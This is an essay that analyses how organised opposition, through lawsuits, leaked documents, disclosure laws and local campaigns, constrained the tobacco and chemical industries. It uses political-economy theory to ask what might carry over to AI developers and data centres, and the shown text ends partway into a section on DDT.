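# How organised opposition constrained tobacco, chemical and fossil fuel companies, and what carries over to AI

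## Terms, theory and how a historical comparison is tested

Organised opposition to an industry is sustained, coordinated action by people outside it (campaign groups, litigants, reporters, local residents) to limit what it does. It has sometimes beaten very rich companies. In 1998, after US states had sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, the largest cigarette makers signed the Master Settlement Agreement, a contract that obliges them to pay 46 states and limit their marketing. Opponents now put similar pressure on AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They also target data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run those models and use large amounts of power and often water. The question is whether organised opposition could bind AI developers as it bound the cigarette makers.

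That depends on what "bind" means. From here on, a constraint is a change that opponents force on an industry, and it comes in five grades.

| Grade | Example from an older industry | What it could look like in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A chemical plant publishes how much of each listed toxic substance it releases | A developer publishes its internal safety tests |
| Payment | Cigarette makers pay US states every year | A developer pays damages to a user's family |
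| Rule | Cigarette makers may no longer advertise on billboards | A law requires outside testing before a model's release |
| Product change | Refiners take the lead out of petrol | A developer withdraws a chatbot feature from children |
| Reduced output | A power company cancels a planned coal plant | A developer cancels a data centre or a training run |

The grades run roughly from least to most burdensome for a company, but one does not necessarily lead to the next. A company can pay out billions and go on selling as much as before, and a disclosure does it little harm if nobody reads it. A claim that a campaign "won" therefore means little without a grade.

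### Why opposition usually loses

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why a small group with a lot at stake tends to defeat a large group whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose a policy would bring each of ten firms 100 million dollars and cost each of a hundred million people 10 dollars, so that each side has a billion dollars at stake, and that 20 million dollars of lobbying would settle the matter. Any one firm could pay for all the lobbying and still come out 80 million dollars ahead, and ten firms can easily meet, split the cost and notice who has not paid. The public could match the sum with 20 cents each. But one person's 20 cents would have practically no effect on the outcome, and if the others succeeded she would keep her 10 dollars whether she gave or not. Just finding out about the policy may take time that is worth more than 10 dollars to her. So she and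 everyone else leave the lobbying to others, and the firms win. Her reasoning would hardly change if the policy cost each person 50 dollars, even though the public would then lose five times what the firms gained.

George Stigler applied this reasoning to government regulation in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry", which uses it to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes or fix prices. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries faces ten well-funded efforts to replace him, while the voters he has protected barely notice. Stigler acknowledged that some rules burden the industry, but he treated them as exceptions. The process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees later became known as regulatory capture.

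Stigler's best evidence came from trucking. In the early 1930s US states limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. He found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where rail hauls were long, so that trucks threatened the railways less. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. His second test, on the licensing of occupations, was much weaker because more than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant. But veterinarians, the only occupation in the sample with a well-defined set of customers (livestock farmers), obtained licensing later in states with a lot of livestock. Stigler reasoned that customers who can act together make a favour harder to obtain.

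A fifty-year reassessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, and some evidence points against the rule. *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) compared the positions of more than a thousand organisations with the fate of 70 EU legislative acts, and concluded that business did worse overall than citizen groups. Business protected itself where few groups were fighting over the law or where the elected European Parliament had a restricted role. This is more consistent with Olson than it first appears, because the public is absent under those conditions. The sample also covers only laws already under debate, so it excludes any proposals that an industry kept off the agenda.

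A rule that does some good can still involve capture. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's example of the requirement that drug makers prove new medicines safe and effective, a cost that large firms can bear far more easily than small ones. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects the same in AI, with the largest technology companies shaping the rules meant to restrain them. He concludes that legislatures should mostly leave AI to general law, such as the law on fraud and on compensation for injury. One can accept his warning without accepting that conclusion. A new AI law belongs in the "rule" row of the table only if it changes what the big developers do, rather than mainly burdening their smaller rivals.

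The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought capture theory too simple. In *The Politics of Regulation*, a 1980 book that DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, reviewed at length, Wilson sorted policies by who gains and who pays:

- Client politics: a few gain and many pay. Sugar growers keep their price supports because shoppers never notice the extra pennies. This is the case that Stigler described.
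- Interest group politics: a few gain and a few pay, as when unions and employers fight over workplace safety.
- Majoritarian politics: nearly everyone gains and nearly everyone pays, as with the creation of the US state pension in 1935.
- Entrepreneurial politics: many gain and a few pay. Closing tax loopholes is an example, and so are most rules against pollution when no strong environmental group exists.

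A law requiring safety tests of AI models would belong to entrepreneurial politics, because a handful of developers would bear the cost and the benefit would be spread over everyone. That is about the worst starting position for a campaign. A dispute over a data centre looks more like interest group politics, because the neighbours who would live with the noise and the power lines also have a lot at stake.

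Two objections to Wilson's scheme apply with some force to AI. The legal scholar Peter Schuck, cited by DeLong, asks what happens in the common situation where nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter on political analysis, replaces Wilson's "concentrated" and "diffuse" with "organised" and "not organised". It argues that who bears a policy's costs is partly a result of politics, so it cannot also be the fixed starting point. On this version, a campaign can change the type of politics it faces by organising people who were not organised before.

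### What can overturn the prediction

Political scientists call the people who do that organising policy entrepreneurs. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann 2026), an interview about their book, Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee describe several, including Alastair Mactaggart, a Californian property developer. Mactaggart gathered signatures to put a privacy law to a public vote. After news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data, state legislators expected his measure to pass, so they hurried through their own law, which they could amend later. Companies immediately began to weaken it. In 2020 Mactaggart therefore put a second measure to voters, more than 50 pages long, that legislators could strengthen but not weaken. It won about 56 percent of the vote.

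Mactaggart also had a scandal to work with. Culpepper and Lee argue that a scandal gives millions of people the same simple information at the same moment, which spares them much of the effort that Olson expected the public not to make. In 2010 Senator Carl Levin used emails that his committee had subpoenaed from Goldman Sachs to show its staff disparaging investments they were selling to clients. Republicans stopped obstructing the financial reform bill within days. Eight years later the government loosened the resulting rules for a further group of banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, which had its own crisis in 2023. By contrast, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed through fraud, left-leaning outlets blamed missing regulation, right-leaning ones blamed a crook, and no common demand emerged. Lee conceded that the average effect across all scandals might be small. Their cases show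 that a scandal can break an industry's hold on policy, but they are a poor guide to how often that happens.

Courts help for a different reason, which is that one injured person can sue without the support of a majority. A lawyer who works for a share of the damages also has a concentrated stake that a member of the general public lacks. In the United States, a lawsuit that survives its early stages reaches discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. An attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, can sue on behalf of the whole state, with taxpayers covering a cost that no single citizen would.

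Opponents also do better when powerful industries are in conflict or the government is divided. An industry that loses from a policy has the same money and organisation as the industry that gains, as when railways fought truckers. Sociologists use the term "political opportunity" for a period when changing conditions make a movement's adversaries vulnerable or newly receptive to it.

Local government is the last of the openings. A county council answers to a few thousand voters, so a few hundred angry residents can put serious pressure on it. The council can refuse a permit or impose a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to new permits or construction. Local victories are vulnerable to preemption, in which a higher level of government passes a law that cancels or forbids stricter local rules. An industry that is losing in fifty towns may therefore need only one state law to reverse those losses.

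### Six tests

A mechanism is the causal route from an act of opposition to a constraint. For example, a lawsuit brings out documents, the documents anger the public, and legislators pass a law. The theory above helps identify the conditions under which a mechanism that worked on cigarettes or chemicals would work on AI.

1. Is there an identifiable victim? A person with lung cancer has far more than 10 dollars at stake. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, who studied international campaigns, found that support comes most easily where vulnerable individuals suffer bodily harm, according to notes on their book at adambrown.info. Yet in Culpepper and Lee's experiments, news stories that featured victims moved opinion about as much as plain accounts of what the company had done, which surprised Lee. Victims may matter more as plaintiffs than as persuaders.
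2. Can anyone prove causation? A court wants evidence that this product caused this injury. A chatbot conversation leaves a transcript. A catastrophe that has not happened leaves nothing.
3. Did the company hide what it knew? Discovery is most damaging when private memos contradict public denials. A company that has published its own warnings has less to expose, though the same warnings can help to show that it foresaw the harm.
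4. Is the defendant or the site within reach? A council can stop a building on land it controls. It has no power over a model trained in another state and delivered over the internet.
5. Is there a substitute? Drivers could go on driving with unleaded petrol. Where nothing else does the job, the customers of an industry become its allies.
6. Is there enough time? *Assessing the Lay of the Land* describes delay as the standard defence against public anger: call for "more study" until attention moves on. Lawsuits take years, and AI developers replace their models within months.

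These are working criteria, and failing one does not rule a mechanism out. For example, few smokers in 1998 had a substitute they liked, but the states still won money from the tobacco companies.

### Famous victories and missing failures

Tobacco is well known because the companies lost. Anyone who looks for what such cases share will overestimate how often opposition works, and may credit tactics that failed campaigns, now forgotten, also used. Social scientists call choosing cases by their outcome "selecting on the dependent variable".

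The sociologist Doug McAdam, in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, describes how he and Hilary Boudet tried to avoid it. They started from places where opposition might have arisen, choosing 20 US communities that companies had proposed as sites for large energy projects with officially recognised environmental risks. Only one produced a movement, which accounted for 24 of the 28 protests in the sample and which McAdam calls short-lived and tame. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project for its jobs. The result also fits poorly with Olson's theory, which predicts that compact groups such as a threatened town will organise. McAdam argues that people don't act on an officially recognised risk until they see it as a shared threat and have an existing group, such as a church, through which to act.

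Groups that do organise seem to have better odds. Abigail Fuller's review of research on nonviolent action reports that William Gamson drew 53 groups at random from the hundreds of challengers active in the United States between 1800 and 1945, and counted 49 percent as successful. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* reports that Paul Burstein sampled policy proposals before Congress in 1989 and 1990, and found that most failed and no single tactic predicted which would pass. These figures describe different things (places, groups and bills), so they can't be multiplied into one probability. They are still a useful check on conclusions drawn only from cigarettes, asbestos and leaded petrol, where opponents eventually won restrictions.

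Even when opponents win a real victory, it can be unclear how much they contributed to it. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the campaign, lawsuit or report. Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, attributes the difficulty to causal complexity, because parties, interest groups, the press and public opinion all exert pressure at the same time as the movement. Researchers estimate the counterfactual indirectly by comparing similar places with and without a campaign, running experiments that randomly assign who reads a news story, or searching company files for the reasons executives gave one another. A real local victory may still leave the industry's output unchanged, as when residents block a data centre and the company builds the same capacity two counties away.

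## Tobacco: what company documents and court records show

Americans smoked about 49 cigarettes per person in 1900 and more than 3,000 in 1950. Lung cancer deaths, which were very rare at the start of the century, rose a couple of decades after smoking did. In *Written Direct*, his sworn testimony for the US government in a later lawsuit, the medical historian Allan Brandt explains why doctors took so long to be sure of the link. A surgeon might notice that nearly all his lung cancer patients smoked, but he couldn't rule out that they had something else in common. In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham compared 684 patients with a control group and found that the disease was very unusual in nonsmokers. In 1953 they produced tumours in mice with cigarette tar, and newspapers covered the result.

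That December the heads of the largest cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to agree on an answer. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that John Hill, a public relations adviser, persuaded them to pay for science rather than avoid it. In January 1954 they announced in 448 newspapers that they would fund research into smoking and health through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Asking for more research was a strong position because it sounded responsible and no single finding could end it. SourceWatch's *The RICO Case against Tobacco* quotes a 1972 memo in which Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, described the strategy of nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

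The tobacco companies' opponents have done the most to establish what the companies knew in the 1950s. In *Decades of Deceit*, Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999) quote documents they obtained as lawyers for the state of Minnesota. In 1953 Claude Teague, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published studies and wrote that clinical data tended to confirm a relationship between heavy smoking and lung cancer. A 1958 report is better evidence than one employee's reading of the literature, because three British scientists, at least one of them from British American Tobacco, had toured the American industry to find out what people there believed. Everyone they met, with one exception from outside the companies, accepted that smoking causes lung cancer. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, the federal judge Gladys Kessler (2006) found that researchers had not reached a consensus before 1964,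 but that the companies had falsely denied a link that their own documents recognised.

### Free airtime and smoke-free rooms

In January 1964 a committee advising the Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesman on public health, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then proposed requiring a warning on every pack and in every advertisement. Congress instead passed a law in 1965 that required the pack warning but barred any compulsory health statement in advertisements until July 1969. In *Banzhaf v. Federal Communications Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that Congress had "settled on half of the FTC's proposed loaf".

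That case began in December 1966, when John Banzhaf, a 26-year-old lawyer, wrote to the New York station WCBS-TV asking for free time to answer its cigarette commercials. Under the "fairness doctrine", broadcasters had to air both sides of a controversial public issue, and Banzhaf argued that a commercial showing smoking as manly and desirable was one side of such an issue. When the station refused, he complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which ruled in June 1967 that any station carrying cigarette commercials must give "a significant amount of time" to the case against smoking, though not equal time. The appeals court upheld the ruling, so Banzhaf's legal argument won airtime that the health charities could never have bought.

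In 1969 the FCC proposed to ban cigarette commercials from radio and television. Congress enacted a ban that took effect in January 1971, and the companies did not fight it very hard. Once the commercials stopped, stations no longer had to give free airtime to anti-smoking messages, and most of those messages disappeared too. Cigarette consumption per adult fell from about 4,280 in 1967 to about 3,990 in 1970, then rose to about 4,150 by 1973. The timing suggests that the free messages reduced sales more than the ban did, although other things also changed in those years.

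A different group of opponents appeared in 1971, when Clara Gouin, a Maryland housewife, founded the Group Against Smokers' Pollution. Similar groups soon formed around the country to demand smoke-free air. Berkeley, California, restricted smoking in restaurants in 1977. When San Francisco gave nonsmoking employees a right to smoke-free workplaces in 1983, the tobacco companies forced a referendum, spent more than a million dollars on it and narrowly lost. Mancur Olson's argument that large groups fail to organise does not fit these campaigns well, because people who share an office with a smoker have a lot at stake every working day, and a few dozen of them can fill a council meeting.

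In 1978 the pollster Roper told the Tobacco Institute that concern about second-hand smoke was the most dangerous development the industry had yet faced. Second-hand smoke exposed smokers' colleagues to a risk that only the smokers could be said to have chosen. According to the European Environment Agency, from the 1970s the companies responded to the issue with the same tactics they had used in the 1950s, paying for research and for criticism of other people's research. Landman and Glantz (2009) report that Philip Morris's "sand in the gears" strategy delayed the federal risk assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years, to December 1992.

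Delay did little against city councils, so the industry turned to state legislatures, which could override them. Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist, explained in 1995 that the companies could not win locally because the health advocates lived there and knew the mayor. Campaign money counted for more in state capitals. There, the industry's lobbyists often offered to accept a weak statewide smoking law in exchange for preemption, so that legislators could vote for something that looked like a health measure. More than 31 states had some form of tobacco preemption at the peak in the 1990s, according to *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption*, and 23 still had it in March 2018.

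Besides blocking local ordinances, preemption made statewide tobacco rules less likely. States have often adopted such rules only after a critical mass of their towns had done so, according to *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control*, and a state that forbids local rules never reaches that point. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* reports that no state had passed a comprehensive smoke-free law by the end of 2001. New York City banned smoking in nearly all bars and restaurants in 2002, and most states followed.

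### Why smokers kept losing in court

Lawyers usually divide tobacco litigation into three waves. In the first, during the 1950s and 1960s, individual smokers sued and lost, mainly on causation. In *Lartigue v. R.J. Reynolds*, which went to trial in 1960, the judge was satisfied that the jury had never got past the question of whether cigarettes had caused Mr Lartigue's cancer. Plaintiffs also had to show that the company could have foreseen the danger. Ciresi and colleagues, who opposed the industry in court, write that its files "surely would have changed the verdict". An industry lawyer, David Hardy, had expressed a similar concern in 1970, when he warned Brown & Williamson that the effect on judge and jury would be "devastating" if a plaintiff ever obtained damaging statements by company employees.

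The tobacco companies gave plaintiffs almost no internal documents in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, according to Walburn, one of Minnesota's lawyers.

When smokers sued again in the 1980s, the science was no longer in serious doubt, so the companies changed their defence. They argued that everybody knew smoking was dangerous, because the packet carried a warning, and that anyone who went on smoking had made a free choice. Health groups had wanted the 1965 warning, but the companies were now using it to defend themselves.

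The companies also made lawsuits expensive for plaintiffs. They resisted every request for documents until a judge ordered them to comply. They obtained confidentiality orders to stop plaintiffs' lawyers from passing documents to one another, so each new lawyer had to start from nothing. They questioned trivial witnesses all over the country. A lawyer for Reynolds, paraphrasing General Patton, wrote in 1988 that his side had won by making the other man spend all his money. This worked because a lawyer who represents one smoker for a share of the damages can lose far more on the case than he could hope to gain.

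The family of Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer, came closest to beating that defence. In 1988 a New Jersey jury ordered the cigarette maker Liggett to pay her husband 400,000 dollars, although it held her 80 percent responsible for her illness. An appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal labelling law barred some claims that the companies had failed to warn smokers, but that smokers could still sue for fraud. The family's lawyers, who had already spent heavily on the case, dropped it. The industry had still never paid a smoker anything, but it was now exposed to fraud claims, and to prove those a plaintiff would need to know what the companies had said in private.

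### Leaks, a whistleblower and 35 million pages

In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the tobacco companies to recover what the state had spent on treating poor people with smoking-related diseases. Because the plaintiff was a state, the companies lost most of the defences they had used against individual smokers. They could not argue that the state had chosen to smoke, and the state could show causation with statistics about thousands of patients, without having to prove what had made any one of them ill. The state also had too many resources for the companies to exhaust through litigation, especially since private law firms took on much of the work in return for a share of the winnings. Other states followed, slowly at first.

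Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's papers. In May 1994 the *New York Times* reported on them, and someone calling himself "Mr. Butts" sent a box of them to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. In a 1963 memo, the company's general counsel wrote that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Weeks before the leak, the heads of seven tobacco companies had sworn to a congressional committee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The company sued to get the papers back and lost. In 1995 the university put them online, and Glantz and his colleagues published an analysis of them in a leading medical journal.

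Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's head of research until the company fired him in 1993, could explain such papers from the inside. In the summer of 1995 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* on camera that the company's former chief executive had known that nicotine was addictive. CBS's lawyers then blocked the broadcast. Wigand had signed a confidentiality agreement, and they feared that the company would sue the network for inducing him to break it. Such a suit could succeed even though everything he said was true. ABC had just apologised to Philip Morris to end a 10 billion dollar libel suit. CBS's chairman, Laurence Tisch, belonged to the family that controlled the cigarette maker Lorillard, and he was selling the network at the time.

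In November 1995 CBS broadcast a version without the interview. Later that month Wigand repeated his account under oath in the Mississippi case. The *Wall Street Journal* published his testimony in January 1996, and CBS showed the interview in February. Newspapers turned obscure filings into a national story, but CBS did not dare to tell it on the country's most watched news programme until a lawsuit had put the same facts on record.

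Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross, which had sued in August 1994, wanted the rest of the files, so their lawyers asked for the companies' own indexes to see what existed before deciding what to demand. The companies replied that many of the documents were privileged communications with their lawyers. The judge agreed with the plaintiffs that privilege does not cover communications that further a crime or fraud, or scientific findings merely routed through a lawyer's office. The companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court, which refused to intervene, and the first of 39,000 disputed documents reached the courtroom in April 1998. *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers, researchers consulted*, in the Minnesota Daily, describes one of them, a Reynolds memo about formally invalidating research reports or having their authors rewrite passages "which appear objectionable".

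Minnesota obtained about 35 million pages of documents in all. On 8 May 1998, just before the jury was due to start deliberating, the companies settled, agreeing to pay the state about 6.1 billion dollars over 25 years and Blue Cross 469 million. They also had to take down their billboards in the state and open their documents to the public. According to MPR News' *10 years ago today* (2008), the companies said they settled because they could not get a fair trial there, and complained of a biased judge. The state's consumer protection law was also tougher than most.

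### The Master Settlement Agreement

In June 1997 the companies and a group of attorneys general had agreed on a much larger national settlement. The industry would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In return it would get protection from class actions and from punitive damages for past conduct. Only Congress could grant that protection. Minnesota's attorney general rejected the deal, as did prominent health advocates who thought the companies should not be able to buy immunity. The Senate's version raised the price to more than $500 billion and removed most of the protection, so the companies withdrew their support and spent about $40 million on advertisements against the bill, which failed in June 1998.

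The Master Settlement Agreement, signed that November, was a smaller deal that did not need Congress. Jayawardhana, Bradford and colleagues (2014) report in *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* that the agreement provided 206 billion dollars to 46 states over 25 years, 1.5 billion over ten years for anti-smoking work, and 250 million for research on youth smoking. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled separately for 40 billion in total. The 46 states dropped their claims, but individual smokers could still sue.

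The payments have no end date, and they depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell. Each year's scheduled sum rises with inflation, by at least 3 percent, and falls if shipments are below their 1997 level. Leaving out some smaller corrections, the formula is

payment = scheduled sum × inflation factor × [1 − 0.98 × (1 − shipments ÷ 1997 shipments)]

If shipments fall by half, the bracket comes to 0.51, so the payment falls by almost half. But the 3 percent annual increase slightly more than doubles the payment over 25 years. An industry that loses half its sales over that time therefore still pays the states about as many dollars as before, though each dollar buys less.

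Each company's share of the bill depends on its share of that year's sales. Each additional pack therefore costs more to sell, as it would under a cigarette tax, and the companies responded as they would to a tax. On the day of the signing, the two largest raised their wholesale price by 45 cents a pack. *Exploring Impacts of Taxes and Hospitality Bans on Cigarette Prices* found that a one-dollar rise in state cigarette tax added about 90 cents to the price in shops. Smokers, many of them poor and addicted, thus paid for much of a settlement that newspapers presented as a punishment for the companies.

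A small manufacturer that had not signed the agreement could have undercut those that had. The agreement therefore pressed the states to pass laws requiring non-signers to put a similar sum per cigarette into escrow. A state that failed to enforce its law risked losing part of its payment if the signers lost market share. States that had sued the big cigarette companies now had a financial reason to protect them from cheaper rivals, much as George Stigler's theory of regulation would predict.

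The agreement also ended the use of billboards, cartoon characters, branded clothing and paid film placement in marketing. Slow Boring's *The forgotten politics of "big tobacco"*, an essay in a politics newsletter, explains that legislation imposing these limits would have conflicted with the constitutional protection of free speech, but a company can sign such rights away in a contract. The industry closed the Tobacco Institute and two research bodies, including the successor of the 1954 committee. It also had to put its litigation documents on the internet and keep adding to them until 2010. Magazine advertisements and discounts remained legal, and the industry's marketing spending rose from 6.7 billion dollars in 1998 to 15.1 billion in 2003. Most of that went on price discounts, which partly offset the price rise.

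The agreement did not specify how the states should spend the money. Michigan put 75 percent of its share into scholarships for high school students. North Carolina gave more than half of its first payments to tobacco growers and the communities around them. Many states sold bonds backed by future payments, which let them spend years of income at once. Repaying investors then depended on people continuing to smoke. In 2015 the states expected more than $25 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes, and planned to spend 1.9 percent of it on tobacco control, according to *State-Specific Prevalence of Current Cigarette Smoking and Smokeless Tobacco Use Among Adults*.

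Jayawardhana and colleagues found that states had weaker tobacco control in years when they received more settlement money per head. They estimated that each extra dollar per resident lowered a state's tobacco control score by 0.316 on an index that runs from about −2 to +4. At that rate, ten more dollars per resident would put an average state below the bottom of the index, so the size of the effect is hard to believe. The result is still good evidence against the assumption that states would automatically spend settlement money on anti-smoking work.

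### What Washington and the World Health Organization added

The FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in March 2000 that Congress had never given the agency that authority. The ruling left the contract with the states as the main national restraint on the industry.

In 1999 the Justice Department also sued the companies, under a racketeering law written for organised crime, hoping at first to recover some 300 billion dollars of profits. In 2006, after a nine-month trial, Kessler ruled that they had defrauded consumers in most of the ways the government alleged. But an appeals court had already decided that the law allowed only orders to prevent future wrongdoing, so she could not impose a large payment. *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, in the Los Angeles Times, called the result a largely moral victory. Kessler banned terms such as "light" and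 "low tar", and ordered the companies to keep making their litigation documents public for 15 years from her judgment. She also ordered them to run advertisements correcting their earlier statements. These appeared in 2017 and 2018, more than sixty years after the meeting at the Plaza, following years of appeals that the American Lung Association recounts in *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

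The documents had more influence abroad. In 2000 an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) used them to show that tobacco companies had worked for years to undermine the WHO. The organisation's members adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003, and it came into force in 2005. More than 180 countries and other parties have joined, but the United States, which signed in 2004, has never ratified it. The treaty commits its parties to measures such as smoke-free public places, large health warnings and limits on advertising, and obliges them to protect health policy from the industry's interests. Leaked and subpoenaed memos are a good part of the reason for that last obligation. For example, *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document showing that the companies knew their voluntary marketing codes did not work,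 and promoted them to head off binding rules.

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, after a 79 to 17 vote in the Senate. The agency can limit the nicotine in cigarettes, but it cannot reduce nicotine to zero or ban cigarettes. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the bill. Its competitors nicknamed the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" and complained that restrictions on advertising and new products would freeze their market shares.

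### Did the lawsuits reduce smoking?

| Year | US adults who smoke cigarettes |
|---|---|
| 1965 | 42.4% |
| 1992 | 26.5% |
| 1998 | 24.1% |
| 2005 | 20.9% |
| 2024 | 9.9% |
| 2025 | 9.1% |

The latest figure comes from preliminary federal survey results that the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids cites in *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026). Because it covers only cigarette smoking, it makes the decline in Americans' nicotine use look larger than it is. In 2024, 18.8 percent of adults still used some tobacco product, counting e-cigarettes (Agaku, 2026).

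More than half of the fall in the smoking rate since 1965 came before the 1998 agreement, and for most of that time the companies almost never lost in court. Whether 1998 looks like a turning point depends on how the decline is measured. In percentage points, the pace barely changed, from about 0.55 points a year between 1965 and 1998 to about 0.56 a year between 1998 and 2025. In relative terms, the decline doubled from about 1.7 percent a year to about 3.5 percent, because the same drop in points is a larger share of a lower rate.

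Health groups and journalists tend to leave the courts out when they explain the decline in smoking. WTOP's *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all time low* (2026) credits taxes, price increases, smoking bans, education campaigns and changes in what people find acceptable. The newsletter Slow Boring argues that indoor bans did more than all the fights over advertising. The bans made smoking inconvenient and slightly shameful, and they passed because most people don't smoke and dislike the smell. Britain's experience supports these explanations. Its adult smoking rate fell from about 46 percent in 1974 to about 12 percent in 2023 without a settlement comparable to the American one, although British campaigners could use the American documents.

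The causes are hard to rank because some of the price increases came from the lawsuits. Economists commonly estimate that a 10 percent rise in price cuts cigarette consumption by about 4 percent. A pack cost a little over 2 dollars in 1998, so the 45-cent increase from the lawsuits raised the price by about a fifth, which implies a drop in consumption of roughly 8 percent. That is a large drop for a single event, but state and federal taxes have since added several times as much to the price.

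The settlement also paid for anti-smoking programmes in states that chose to spend the money that way. *Effective Tobacco Control in Washington State* reports that tobacco control spending there rose from 19 cents per resident in 2000 to 2.51 dollars in 2001, after the state had set aside settlement money for it. Between 2001 and 2005 adult smoking fell from 22.5 to 17.6 percent in Washington and from 22.7 to 20.9 percent nationally. The state also raised its cigarette tax in that period, so the programme can't account for all of the difference. *State tobacco control expenditures and tax paid cigarette sales* (Tauras, Xu and colleagues, 2018) covered the whole country from 2008 to 2012 and also found lower sales where states spent more. California funded its anti-smoking work without a lawsuit, through Proposition 99, a cigarette tax increase that voters passed in 1988. By one well-known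 estimate, the measure had cut yearly sales by about 26 packs per person by 2000.

The evidence suggests that taxes, smoke-free rules and changing norms were the main causes of the decline. Litigation contributed a one-off price rise, money that most states spent on things other than tobacco control, and documents that damaged the industry's standing with legislators. The effect of the documents is the hardest to measure, but it may have been large, since in 2009 Congress gave the FDA the kind of authority over tobacco that it had refused to grant in 1998.

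### What an archive built by lawsuits can prove

The Minnesota warehouse held 93 million pages when it closed after 23 years, according to The Royal Gazette's *The archive that exposed Big Tobacco*. Such a collection is very good evidence of who knew what, and when. A company cannot easily explain away a dated memo from a named executive, particularly if it was denying the same fact in public. Researchers can also check the documents against other records. *The "Ultimate Prize" for Big Tobacco* describes how two researchers compared British American Tobacco's internal sales figures for China with official import statistics and found large discrepancies that pointed to smuggling.

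The archive is a biased sample of the industry's papers. In 2004 the court in the racketeering case sanctioned Philip Morris for destroying evidence and found eleven executives and officers at fault, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's history of the case. Companies withheld other papers as legally privileged. Japan Tobacco never signed the 1998 agreement, so it did not have to open its files, and *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* counts that secrecy among the company's commercial advantages. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* concludes that, because of the destruction, its findings probably understate what the industry did. That is reasonable, but the way documents are selected can also lead researchers to overstate it. Minnesota's lawyers picked out the papers that best served their case, and someone who searches millions of pages for scandal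 will find more of it than a random sample would contain. For instance, *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* narrowed more than 15,000 documents to about 416.

Company files are also weak evidence of a company's influence on anyone else. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* describes how Philip Morris and Reynolds prepared messages for an expert committee that was writing a report for the FDA. Their files can show that they tried to influence the committee and were pleased with its conclusions, but the committee might have written the same report without them. Public relations staff also have an incentive to tell their employers that a campaign worked. The same caution applies to the claim that manufactured doubt kept millions of people smoking. The claim is very plausible, and the industry paid for doubt for decades as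 though it believed it, but proving it would require data on smokers.

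## Chemicals: what lawsuits, disclosure laws and community campaigns achieved

Opponents of the chemical industry started with less information than opponents of tobacco. Smokers knew they were smoking, but people who drank well water near a factory usually did not know which chemicals were in it, and often only the manufacturer had studied the chemicals' effects on animals. Campaigners had to find out about a hazard, or make somebody else find out, before they could demand action.

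### DDT

DDT kills insects cheaply and keeps working for months. The US armed forces used it against typhus and malaria in the Second World War, and after 1945 farmers, foresters and towns sprayed it widely. Because DDT breaks down slowly and dissolves in fat, it becomes more concentrated at each step up the food chain. In 1945 Rachel Carson, a biologist at the US Fish and Wildlife Service, offered a magazine an article on DDT's dangers to wildlife, but the magazine turned it down. Her book *Silent Spring* came out in 1962 and became a best-seller.

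Before *Silent Spring* was published, the pesticide maker Velsicol hinted to Rachel Carson's publisher that it might sue. The industry's trade association spent about $250,000 on a campaign against the book, and Monsanto circulated a parody about a country overrun by insects. The attacks brought Carson more readers, and in May 1963 President Kennedy's science advisers largely agreed with her. Yet DDT stayed on the market for another nine years. The Department of Agriculture, which existed to help farmers, decided which pesticides companies could sell.

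In 1966 Victor Yannacone, the lawyer for a group of scientists on Long Island, sued the county's mosquito commission, and a judge temporarily stopped it from spraying DDT. The group founded the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) in 1967. A year later EDF obtained a long public hearing in Wisconsin on whether DDT polluted the state's waters. At the hearing, its lawyers could cross-examine the industry's experts under oath.

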